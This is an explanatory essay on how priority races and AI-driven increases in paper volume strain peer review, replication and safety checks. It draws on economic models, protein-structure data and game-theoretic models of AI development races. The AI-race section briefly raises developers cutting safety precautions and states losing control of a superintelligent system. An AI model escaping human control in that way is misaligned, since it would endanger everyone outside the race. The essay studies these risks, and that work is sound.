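# Scientific Priority Races and Verification Norms in the Age of Automated Discovery

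## How science awards credit for being first, and how it checks claims

In science, priority is the credit a person or group earns by being first to make a discovery public. A priority race begins when two or more parties work on the same result and each knows or fears that another may publish first. Most of these races are between laboratories, but states also race one another, and so do companies, as in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

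Before relying on a claim, scientists also expect that independent experts have reviewed it, that others can repeat the result, that the work has passed safety checks, and that the methods are public. These expectations are called verification norms. Meeting them takes time, and scientists in a race have a reason to save time. Does pressure on a country to be first, combined with AI that speeds up research, weaken these norms?

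President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI-driven science, with an order that places the United States "in a race for global technology dominance" (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). This is an example of national pressure, meaning the demand, funding or prestige that a government attaches to its own country being first.

Journals are receiving far more papers. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the economist Peter Achim cites publishers' figures showing that submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to Springer Nature grew by more than 30 percent in 2025. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by perhaps 4 to 6 percent a year over much of the twentieth century. AI may not explain the whole increase, but Achim cites an estimate that scientists who adopt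 language models produce between 24 and 89 percent more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. Reviewing these submissions uses checking capacity, the expert time and tools available to test claims in a given period. If Elsevier's reviewers gave the same total hours in both years, the average submission got about a sixth less of their time in 2025, even if nobody wanted weaker checks.

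### The priority rule

In "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why scientists care so much about being first. He argued that scientists cannot own a law of nature or charge others for using it. Their only property is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result, a phrase that Hill and Stein (2025) quote at the head of *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Merton therefore traced priority disputes to the institution of science rather than to scientists' vanity. He pointed out that bystanders with nothing to gain, often compatriots of one of the rivals, joined in.

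Fifteen years earlier, in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), Merton had described the norms that he thought held science together. Scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them. Findings belong to everybody, so scientists should not keep them secret. The norm that matters most for checking is organised scepticism, which requires scientists to suspend judgement and test every claim against evidence and logic. Merton granted that competition for priority might tempt people to cheat, but thought they would have little opportunity because fellow experts police one another so closely. If that checking weakens, his argument no longer gives a reason not to worry about competition.

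Merton worried about what happens when national loyalty conflicts with impersonal judgement. His example was 1914, when German, French and English scientists accused one another of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. He still expected impersonal criteria to settle rival claims "sooner or later". A long delay may be acceptable for a theorem, but it may not be for a new drug or a rocket.

The economists Dasgupta and David examined what purpose the priority rule serves in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) gives the fullest accessible account of the reasoning. Outsiders cannot see how hard a scientist works, so paying for effort encourages slacking, as does a flat fee for entering the race. They can,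 however, inspect a published result. Paying by rank, as tennis tournaments do, also fails because a runner-up could copy the winner's paper and claim to have reached the result independently. The remaining option is to give nearly all the credit to whoever comes first and pay a salary for teaching so that the losers can make a living.

The priority rule also encourages scientists to disclose their results, because they get credit for a discovery only once they publish it. Publication lets peers screen the finding and remove errors. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, likewise argued that openness speeds up validation and spares other teams from duplicating the work. The rule therefore encourages openness as well as haste, which complicates the argument that races cause secrecy.

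Before they publish, though, scientists have good reason to hide unfinished work that a rival might complete. If a discovery could make money, the secrecy can continue after it is made. Barba Navaretti and colleagues describe how researchers at Bell Laboratories made the first point-contact transistor in late December 1947. The company wanted to understand the device better for its patents, while the inventors wanted to publish to secure their priority. Bell kept the discovery secret for about seven months.

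Hill and Stein measured the reward for being first in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps each deposit hidden until release, usually for two to six months, so Hill and Stein could find 1,611 races in which teams had finished the same structure without seeing each other's result. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners. This is far from winner-take-all, since the loser still collected 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 researchers in the field, they put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent (the records show about 3 percent) and the citation loss at 59 percent. Researchers presumably hurry according to the losses they fear, so a race can be more intense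 than its stakes justify. Some journals now offer a grace period in which they will still consider a beaten paper, apparently to reduce this pressure.

In the economists' account, scientists care who makes a discovery, but society cares only that somebody does. Merton's work on multiple discovery supports society's indifference. The blog post *Merton's sociology of science* (2009) quotes a passage in which he counted thousands of cases of scientists independently finding the same thing, and concluded that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking. If so, a country that waits for a result to be checked would usually lose some months of credit but seldom the knowledge itself, and a funder who does not mind who wins can insist on the check. National pressure changes this, because a government that wants its own scientists to win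 shares their impatience and no longer wants to slow them down, though it is best placed to do so.

Dasgupta and David raised a related worry in the conclusion to their 1994 paper, published in Chinese as *通向新科学经济学* (2021). They described the institutions of open science as intricate, crudely built in places, and vulnerable to careless experiments made for the sake of faster national growth or military security. They meant this as a reminder to policymakers and did not claim to have a remedy.

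### Four kinds of checking

Peer review is the most familiar check on scientific claims. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually unpaid, who advise on whether to publish it. They work from the paper, and few rerun the analysis and almost none repeat the experiment, so they can catch a weak argument or a missing control but will mostly miss invented data or a mistake in code they never saw. Editors also have to decide which papers deserve close attention, and they judge partly by how polished a manuscript looks. AI makes that signal unreliable. Achim cites evidence that among manuscripts written with a language model's help, more sophisticated prose goes with lower success in getting published, the reverse of the pattern in papers that people wrote unaided.

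Many scientists post a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read, before a journal has reviewed it. On arXiv, a preprint server popular with physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, submissions rose from 248,823 in 2024 to 284,486 in 2025. Scientists can claim priority as soon as they post a preprint, and the review follows months later or never. The practice varies a good deal by field, and 80 percent of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey rarely or never circulate preprints.

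Replication means that another team repeats the work, normally after publication, though often nobody does. It can reveal problems that reviewers cannot see, but the priority rule gives little credit for it. David compares this with mining, where a second miner who brings up a ton of coal earns about as much as the first. A second paper that repeats the first brings its author very little credit, even though it helps others judge whether the finding is reliable. Replication can also mislead. Two teams that share a faulty instrument will agree with each other, and a team may fail to reproduce a sound result because part of the skill was never written down. Barba Navaretti and colleagues call this unwritten skill tacit knowledge, which passes from person to person by demonstration.

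Ethics boards, biosafety committees, regulators and engineers with the authority to stop a launch need to find out beforehand whether the work could hurt someone. This is separate from checking whether a claim is true, since a reckless experiment can produce a true claim. Merton's norms of 1942 contain no rule about harm, though he remarked in a later footnote that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the consequences of their work. The priority rule does not encourage safety either, because nobody earns credit for preventing an accident. Safety reviewers mostly miss hazards that no one has thought to list, and they are in a weak position if they report to the person whose deadline they might delay.

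Open methods make the other checks possible. Researchers publish their data, code and procedures with the result so that anyone can look for mistakes. Without them, in David's view, a result is closer to a magical performance than to a contribution to reliable knowledge. The Protein Data Bank shows how a field can reconcile openness with rivalry. Crystallographers were unusually secretive, and as a compromise, the archive required their data at publication but no sooner. Openness only permits checking, though, and many open datasets may go unread.

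Any of these can be more or less independent. An independent check is a test of a claim by people who did not make the claim and do not answer to those who did. A company's replication of its own result is useful, but it is not an independent check.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics allows a stricter test. A formal proof is a proof written so that a program can confirm every step, and Lean is a widely used program of this kind. Here is a complete theorem in it:

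```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that for any two natural numbers *a* and *b* (the whole numbers from zero up), *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. The part after it is the proof, which here points to a fact already in Lean's library. Lean checks whether the proof establishes exactly that statement. If the right-hand side of the equation were changed to `b + b`, Lean would reject the theorem, however eminent its author. Lean can also run continuously, so formal proof is one of the few ways to expand checking capacity quickly.

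Lean also accepts this:

```
theorem surprise : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

Here `rfl` proves the equation because both sides evaluate to the same value. The natural numbers include no negatives, and Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. The proof is correct, but a reader who took the minus sign in its everyday sense would believe something false. Somebody therefore has to do a statement check, confirming that the formal theorem means the same as its announcement. This takes a moment for a one-line example, but the statement of a research result may rest on many definitions that could each mislead in this way, and checking it then needs an expert.

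A valid formal proof establishes that a theorem is correct, provided the formal statement expresses it accurately. Lean can check such a proof, but it cannot determine whether anyone understands why the theorem is true, whether earlier work got its due credit, or whether others can see and use the method. It also cannot check a laboratory measurement. Lean can therefore test only some of the results of automated discovery, meaning research in which AI systems produce the hypotheses, experiments or proofs while people set the task.

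### What erosion would be

Erosion is a lasting fall in how much checking claims receive, how early it comes, how independent the checkers are, or how open the claims and their methods are to outsiders. These can move in opposite directions. Preprints made results more open but meant that review came later. A company that formalises a proof before announcing it has checked more and earlier than mathematicians usually do, but if it keeps the proof private, its work is less open to outsiders. If a journal rushes its reviews during an epidemic and then returns to its old pace, that is not erosion, because the change was temporary.

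The present race did not cause every decline in checking. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of review invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015, well before generative AI. If checking has weakened as much in fields that no government cares about as in those where governments want to win, then the volume of work to be checked is a better explanation than national competition.

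Races that left checking unchanged or made it stricter would count against the thesis, and such races are quite possible. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find mistakes, and a government in a hurry can pay for more reviewers and better instruments. Losing teams also do some checking unintentionally. In Hill and Stein's data, 85 percent of the beaten projects were still published, and because those teams had finished before the winner's structure became public, each provided an independent second determination of the same molecule's structure.

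The thesis is that national pressure leaves researchers and reviewers less time, which weakens checks and lets more error or harm go undetected. AI can also reduce the time spent on each claim, even without a deadline, by giving the same reviewers more claims to check. But pressure may bring money for checkers instead of shortening schedules, and better tools may make up for lost time, as Lean can in mathematics. Weaker checks may also let through little extra error if the dropped checks weren't catching much. Evidence that reviews got shorter, or that a disaster happened during a race, is therefore not enough to show that the race caused harm.

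## Models of racing and of limited checking capacity

A race can lower the quality of research even if every scientist in it is honest, because each must weigh another month of checking against the risk that a rival publishes first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) develops a model of this trade-off that can be tested on the Protein Data Bank.

In the model, two scientists hope to work on the same project. Each first decides how much to invest in getting started, which in structural biology mostly means trying to grow a usable protein crystal. More investment raises the probability of success, *g*, with diminishing returns. A scientist who gets started then chooses *m*, the time to let the project mature before publishing. Quality, *Q*(*m*), rises with *m* at a decreasing rate. The finished project's value is its quality multiplied by its potential, the importance experts could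 see in advance, such as a protein's relevance to a drug. Whoever publishes first gets credit *w* for each unit of that value, and the other scientist gets a smaller credit *l*. The model also discounts later results at a rate *r*, because a result next year is worth less than the same result today.

Neither scientist can see what the other is doing. Each knows the probability that she has a rival, and believes that the rival may have started at any time up to Δ before or after her.

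A scientist who is sure that she has no rival keeps working until the rate at which quality is still improving, *Q*′/*Q*, has fallen to *r*. One who may have a rival stops earlier, at the point where

*Q*′/*Q* = *r* + *g*(*w* − *l*) / [Δ(2*w* − *g*(*w* − *l*))]

The fraction on the right measures the pressure from the race. It grows when a rival is more likely, when the reward for first place is much larger than for second, and when rivals tend to start at about the same time. If the two rewards are equal, the fraction is zero and the race does no damage.

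Hill and Stein's earlier figures for citations give a rough idea of the fraction's size. If there is certainly a rival, Δ is 1, and citations are a fair measure of credit, the fraction is about 0.12 with the actual loss of 21 percent. With the feared loss of 59 percent, it is about 0.42, roughly three and a half times as much.

The investment stage explains why the most promising projects are the most rushed. Both scientists see the same potential, so both invest more in a more promising project. Each is then more likely to face a rival, so both publish sooner. Each scientist invests less if she expects the other to invest more, but Hill and Stein prove that this cannot reverse the result. If a more promising project attracted less investment, anyone working on it would be less likely to have a rival and could take more time. With more potential and less competition, the project would then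 attract more investment, which contradicts the assumption.

A planner who did not care who won would stop when *Q*′/*Q* equals *r*, just as the scientist without a rival does. Competition therefore ends projects too early for society. Speed is still sometimes best, since in an epidemic *r* is high for everybody and the planner would hurry too. The model does not include a government, but one that wanted its own scientists to win might offer large prizes for coming first, which would widen the gap between *w* and *l*, or subsidise entry into a few fashionable topics, which would raise *g*. Either policy would shorten projects.

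### An example with numbers

The effect of AI is easier to see in a simpler case, made up for illustration. Only first place counts, and delay matters only because a rival may publish first. Rivals publish at random at a steady rate λ, so the chance that none has published by time *m* is e^(−λ*m*). Quality after checking for time *m* is 1 − e^(−*cm*), where *c* is the speed of checking. The scientist chooses *m* to maximise the product of this chance and quality. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−*cm*) = λ/(*c* + λ), so the quality of the published work is *c*/(*c* + λ).

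With time measured in months, *c* = 1 and λ = 0.25, the scientist publishes after 1.6 months, at a quality of 0.80. If AI makes her rivals ten times faster but does not speed up her checking, λ rises to 2.5 and she publishes after ten days, at a quality of 0.29. If AI also makes her checking ten times faster, quality returns to 0.80 and she publishes after five days. Quality depends only on the ratio between the two speeds. Lean can plausibly keep that ratio steady for a mathematician, but patients in a clinical trial still take as long to respond as before.

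So far the loser has received nothing. If she keeps some credit, the example needs a cost of delay, because otherwise a scientist with no hope of winning might go on checking forever. With a cost of 5 percent a month, the best choices give these qualities:

| Rate at which rivals publish | Loser gets nothing | Loser gets half the winner's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 a month | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 a month | 0.28 | 0.95 |

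When the loser gets half the winner's credit, faster rivals lead to better work. The scientist will probably lose to them whatever she does, so she stops racing and does the work properly for second-place credit. If second place is worth less than about a fifth of first, she races anyway. The grace periods that some journals offer to scooped papers therefore look more useful as research speeds up, at least while there are few rivals. The tenth team to report the same result would probably not get half the credit under any journal policy.

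### Which reforms help

Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan reached a similar view of grace periods by a different method. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021) simulates a population of scientists who differ in how large a sample they collect before publishing. Larger samples make studies more reliable but take longer to collect, and each new generation tends to copy the scientists who did best. According to Tiokhin's summary in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, rewarding priority pushed the population towards small, unreliable studies, especially as competition grew, and protecting scooped scientists pushed it back towards larger samples.

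Many critics of science want journals to publish more negative results, meaning studies that fail to find an effect. In the simulation, higher rewards for negative results made research worse. A publication earned the same reward however weak the study was, and small studies often miss real effects, so running many small studies became an easy way to earn credit.

In a model of scientific competition, making studies take more work to start improved research. Suppose each participant takes a day to test. A scientist who tests 20 people per study can finish five studies in the time a colleague needs to test 100. If every study first requires 20 days of paperwork, such as registering the plan in advance, the advantage of the smaller studies falls to three to one. This is worrying for automated discovery because AI reduces the work of starting a study, and some of that tedious work may have been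 discouraging careless studies.

A referee at a journal that did not publish the paper by Tiokhin and his colleagues called its main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". That criticism is fair and applies to most models in this field, which are useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion needs. None of the paper's referees checked the code, so the team hired someone to do it.

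### When claims outnumber checks

So far the authors have done the checking themselves, before publication. Once they submit a paper, the checking depends on other people's time. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, define verification pressure as

Λ = *RC*/*B*

where *R* is the number of claims arriving in a given period, *C* is the cost of checking one of them decisively, and *B* is the checking capacity. The share of claims that get a proper check is 1 if Λ is at most 1, and 1/Λ if it is higher. A field that receives 1,000 claims a month, needs five hours for each and has 5,000 reviewer hours is exactly keeping up. If AI raises the number of claims to 2,500, Λ rises to 2.5 and reviewers can check only 40 percent. A tool that cut the time per check to two hours would bring Λ back to 1.

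In work by You and colleagues, the effort of a decisive check is the hours spent divided by the share of the question that the evidence settles. Checking a proof may take 200 hours, but it settles the whole question, so the effort is 200 hours. Spending 40 hours on a noisy experiment that settles only a tenth of the question counts as 400 hours.

Reviewers judge the claims they don't check by appearances. If their errors on unchecked papers vary as much as the papers' true worth does, and they check 40 percent of papers, the formula in You et al. gives a correlation of 0.86 between scores and true worth. This is probably too high, because the formula averages a checked and an unchecked score for every paper, although You et al. assume that each paper gets only one or the other. Under that assumption, the correlation is 0.79.

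Authors respond by dividing their effort between making the work right and making it look good. Suppose the first bit of real effort is worth 1 to an author, the value of further effort falls steadily to zero, and polish helps only on the 60 percent of papers that nobody checks. If a unit of polish is worth 0.5 on those papers, the author puts 70 percent of her effort into being right. If AI raises that value to 2, she puts in none. You and colleagues conclude that a journal can still look reliable after its authors have lost the incentive to be careful, because its reputation dates from a time when it could check more.

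They also call this collapse inevitable, which assumes that checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply and become easier to polish. Their own remedy is to raise that capacity by having AI test code and evidence instead of predicting human reviewers' scores. In the model, reviewers also choose what to check at random. Editors who used their 40 percent on the claims that would do the most harm if false could limit the damage considerably.

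Achim's model gives the editor this freedom and more. She divides the available reviewing time as well as possible given what she can see, but making research easier to produce can still reduce verified knowledge, by which he means the expected scientific contribution that review establishes. This happens because authors know how good their ideas are, while the editor sees only a paper's scope, roughly how ambitious and elaborate it is. As long as scope is hard to produce, it indicates how good an idea is, because authors with weak ideas find it harder to produce.

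Suppose that review of an ambitious paper is worth 10 units of effort to its author and review of a modest paper is worth 6. An author with a weak idea will not write the ambitious version if it takes 5 more units of effort, but she will if AI cuts the extra effort to 1. The editor can demand more scope until imitation takes 4 extra units, but reviewers then have to read all the added material. Or the editor can make the two kinds of review more alike, which takes scrutiny away from the strongest work and gives more to the weakest. Either way, an hour of reviewing establishes less than before.

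In Achim's model, reviewers give time according to how much they expect it to contribute, so they give less after the original loss, which makes the loss larger. If 1 percent more reviewing time would yield 0.5 percent more verified knowledge, and the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, the reduction in reviewing time multiplies the original loss by 1.33.

Achim proves that once research takes little enough money and effort to produce, verified knowledge stops growing and may fall. Whether it keeps falling depends on further conditions, and it levels off if the editor ends up treating all authors alike. If the editor could see quality directly, reducing the money and effort needed would never reduce verified knowledge. Achim doesn't claim that society is worse off overall, because those savings are also a benefit.

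His remedies follow from the mechanism:

- Automatic checks of code, calculations and formal proofs make each reviewing hour go further.
- Early signals of quality that authors can't easily fake let the editor rely less on scope.
- A submission fee that rises with scope can replace the lost deterrent. In the example, an extra 3.5 for the ambitious version would keep the weak author out. A flat fee would not, because it adds the same amount to both versions, and journal fees are usually flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6 percent charged one, with a median of $143.
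- Authors could also buy reviewing time at a market price. This works best on paper. In practice, as Achim points out, paying by the hour or by the report rewards neither care nor thoroughness.

Nobody in his model is racing. Cheaper production causes the bottleneck with no prize for being first and no government involved.

### Races between states and AI developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build powerful AI, and suggested that the same reasoning applies to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, including people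 outside the race. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is 0 if the team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

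Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
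| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Halving enmity helps a lot, particularly with five teams. National pressure fits most naturally into the model as enmity, because a government that treats a foreign success as a defeat raises *e* for its own teams.

Less intuitively, information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak drops precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. In general, though, it is hard to keep teams ignorant of each other's progress, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The dangerous information is how close each rival is, so their result is not an argument against open science. A laboratory can publish finished work and its methods without revealing its progress on the next project.

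The size of the risk depends on whom the disaster harms. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe development is slower and costlier, but a disaster sets back only the developers who skipped precautions. Most scientific errors are closer to this case. A false protein structure embarrasses its authors and wastes other people's time, but research in the field continues. An escaped pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' case.

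Critics of racing often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this is the wrong game for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a state that races invites a preemptive attack and risks losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower. Even if the state keeps control, whoever runs the system gains enormous power at home. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman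 call this a trust dilemma, and the remedy is a way to confirm that the other side is complying. Their argument depends on these dangers, however, and a government that wants its mathematicians to prove a theorem first has no comparable reason to hold back.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also disputes the prisoner's dilemma model, arguing that advocates of racing overrate the prize and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, finds that whether states race depends mainly on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. If the states consider catastrophe a small harm compared with losing, both race, especially when they are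 nearly level. If they consider it a very large harm, both pause even without an agreement. Between these extremes, there are conditions in which both would pause if they trusted each other, and others in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. A state that underestimates the danger can therefore race when it shouldn't.

### What the models leave out

In Hill and Stein's model, better work earns more credit, so a scientist who stops early gives up some credit. This assumption fits structural biology, where every structure in the archive has a quality score. In fields where it takes years to tell good work from bad, a hasty paper may earn as much credit as a careful one, and races could do more damage than the model implies.

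The models mostly stop at publication, although others may correct a poor result later. Hill and Stein find that later work eventually recovers most of the lost quality in protein structures, but many experiments have to be done twice. None of the models of scientific publishing includes a government that pays for more reviewers, which would raise *B*. They also reduce quality to a single number and leave out whether anyone understands the result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would encourage secrecy, but none of these models includes a term for openness in its equations.

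Some of these predictions can be tested. If Hill and Stein are right, scientists who compete for priority should finish important projects faster and do them worse, and both effects should be much weaker among scientists who gain little by being first. The comparison is needed because important proteins might be harder to solve, which could also lower quality. The example with λ and *c* implies that AI should harm quality less in formal mathematics, where checking has also sped up, than in laboratory fields.

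Comparing journals could separate the two accounts of overload. If volume is the problem, as the formula from You and colleagues implies, journals whose submissions have stayed level should keep up with their checking. In Achim's model, reviewers may withdraw even from those journals because the average review has become less worthwhile, and journals with hard-to-fake signals of quality should suffer least.

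The models of states are much harder to test, since nobody can measure enmity or rerun a race to count the disasters. Laboratory games can partly substitute for such tests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, much as Armstrong and colleagues would expect of a team that knows it is weak. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, which a model cannot capture if teams choose their level of safety only once, at the start.

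## Experiments and statistics on competition and research quality

The models predict that people who race will settle for less evidence. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) tested this on 260 students at Arizona State University. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, clicked on tiles to reveal whether they were yellow or blue, and guessed which colour was more common. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents. If a player has opened seven tiles, six of them yellow, and each remaining tile is equally likely to be either colour, yellow is the right answer 88 percent of the time. Opening more tiles would make the guess safer but leave less time for the next grid.

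Some players had 20 minutes to solve as many grids as they could. Others raced against the recorded answers of an earlier player and earned nothing for any grid that player had already solved correctly. The racers opened 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and were 7 percentage points less accurate.

Competition might also have the benefit of making people work harder. To test this, Tiokhin and Derex ran a second version in which players had to solve an arithmetic problem before opening each tile, so a fast worker could beat a rival without giving up any evidence. Players who faced competition solved the problems no faster than those who didn't, opened 3.1 fewer tiles, and again lost 7 points of accuracy. Earlier experiments, however, found that competition makes people work harder, and Tiokhin and Derex suspect that guessing early was an easier way to win their game than working faster.

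The journal accepted the design before the experiment began, so the researchers could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards. It is less clear how far the result applies to science. A wrong guess lost a player as much as a right one earned, whereas a wrong paper often brings its author no penalty, so scientists may have more reason to rush. On the other hand, scientists can choose problems that nobody else is working on, and they suffer later if they build on their own mistakes. Players in the race also competed against a recording of someone who had not been racing, so the two could not push each other to go faster. The game shows what individuals do when they personally gain by being first, not how nations behave. A government that wants to be first has to work through laboratories, and the game has no laboratories, funders or reviewers.

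### Protein structures

Hill and Stein tested their model on working scientists. The model predicts that the most promising projects will be the most rushed, so they had to measure how promising a protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They gave a statistical procedure more than 4,000 variables, such as the organism a protein came from and the number of papers already written about it, to predict how often scientists would cite the finished structure. The predictions account for only about 18 percent of the variation in actual citation ranks, but they use only information that scientists could have known at the start.

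To measure quality, they combined three scores that the Protein Data Bank gives every structure. The first, resolution, is the finest detail that the X-ray data can show, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre); smaller values are better. The second measures how well the protein model predicts data that its authors did not use to build it. The third counts places where the protein chain bends at an implausible angle.

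Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of promise with structures at the 10th. About 10 percent of the more promising structures were in races, compared with 6 percent of the less promising ones. Scientists finished the more promising structures two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a drop that would move an average structure to about the 25th percentile.

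Important proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for a protein's size, a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the gap by only a tenth, but size doesn't capture all of the difficulty. Hill and Stein turned to structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, against 83 percent for university and company scientists, so they had much less to gain from being first. The two sets of scientists did equally good work on the least promising proteins. Quality fell in both on more promising ones, but much further among the scientists competing for priority. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups may have cared a little about priority too.

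The most direct comparison gives the weakest evidence that competition lowers quality. Teams that were in a race took about five months less than other teams, but their structures were almost as good (0.018 standard deviations worse, well inside the margin of error). Hill and Stein attribute this to a noisy measure of competition, since scientists hurry because they fear a rival, and most who fear one turn out not to have one. This is plausible, because structural biologists greatly overestimate the risk of losing a race. To get around the problem, Hill and Stein looked at human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses. Their structures were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, took about two months less and were 0.2 standard deviations worse. But if the extra races alone caused that drop, a race would lower quality by seven standard deviations,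 which is hard to believe. Either the fear of competition rises much more for human proteins than the number of recorded races does, or human proteins differ in some other way.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked scientists how they would finish a project, randomly telling some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was very likely. Among the 309 structural biologists who answered, the first group said they would spend 17 months and the second group 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks. Their score on an index of six checks was 3.4 percent lower, and the two most substantial checks, repeating the key experiments and running extra ones, were 5 to 10 percent lower. Answers from more than 8,000 scientists in ten fields mostly showed the same pattern, though only about 8 percent of those invited replied. Time fell by about a third while checks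 fell only slightly, which suggests that scientists would save much of the time in other ways, perhaps by working longer hours or putting other projects aside. They may also be more willing to admit to hurrying than to skipping a check.

Poor structures matter because other people use them. Designing a drug around a protein takes a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better, and 35 percent of the structures from university and company scientists fell short of that. Later teams usually had to start again with a new crystal to improve on them. Hill and Stein multiplied the number of repeats by the cost of solving a structure. Their smallest count, 18,963 repeats at $80,000 each, gives $1.5 billion since 1971, and their largest, 54,816 at $160,000, gives $8.8 billion. Both totals count every repeat as a result of racing, although biologists would presumably have redone some structures anyway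 as their instruments improved. They also leave out the harm from waiting an average of 3.1 years for someone to improve on a structure. Hill and Stein claim only to have estimated the order of magnitude.

The archive takes structures from all over the world, but the study does not compare countries. Governments paid for the genomics groups, and the American programme cost nearly $1 billion between 2000 and 2015. Across all genomics groups, structures were deposited an average of seven months after the data were collected, compared with about 20 months for other scientists. The groups seldom stopped to write a paper, which probably explains most of the gap. A government can therefore pay for quick and careful science without setting up a race. The data cannot show what happens when a government demands that its own scientists beat another country's.

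### What losing costs

In Hill and Stein's companion study of scooped teams, scientists overestimated the citations they would lose and underestimated their chances of publishing. They put a scooped team's chance of publication at 67 percent, but 85 percent of such projects were published.

Scooped papers lose citations mostly because they appear in less prestigious journals. They were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, and when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the citation gap shrank from 21 percent to 4 percent. Editors could therefore remove much of the penalty themselves. Scooped scientists' later work also received 20 percent fewer citations. The drop was 34 percent for newcomers and 16 percent for veterans, so newcomers have more reason to hurry.

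Being first did not guarantee the larger share of credit. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it got 65 percent of the pair's citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent. Countries that hope to build a scientific reputation by winning races may also get less credit than they expect, although Hill and Stein compared laboratories, not countries.

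One of their races was between teams at Leiden University in the Netherlands and the University of California, Irvine. The Leiden team collected data on an enzyme complex in February 2012, seven months before the Irvine team, but Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39. The Leiden team reported that the two structures were "essentially identical" in how the proteins fitted together, so it had independently confirmed the Irvine result.

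Teams that lost at an earlier stage, after collecting data but before depositing a structure, took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that had already finished when they lost, and they added more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. This fits the earlier example in which a scientist who expects to come second, and still gets some credit, does the work properly. Some of these teams also used the winner's structure to help solve their own, so their work was a less independent check.

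### Paying scientists to publish

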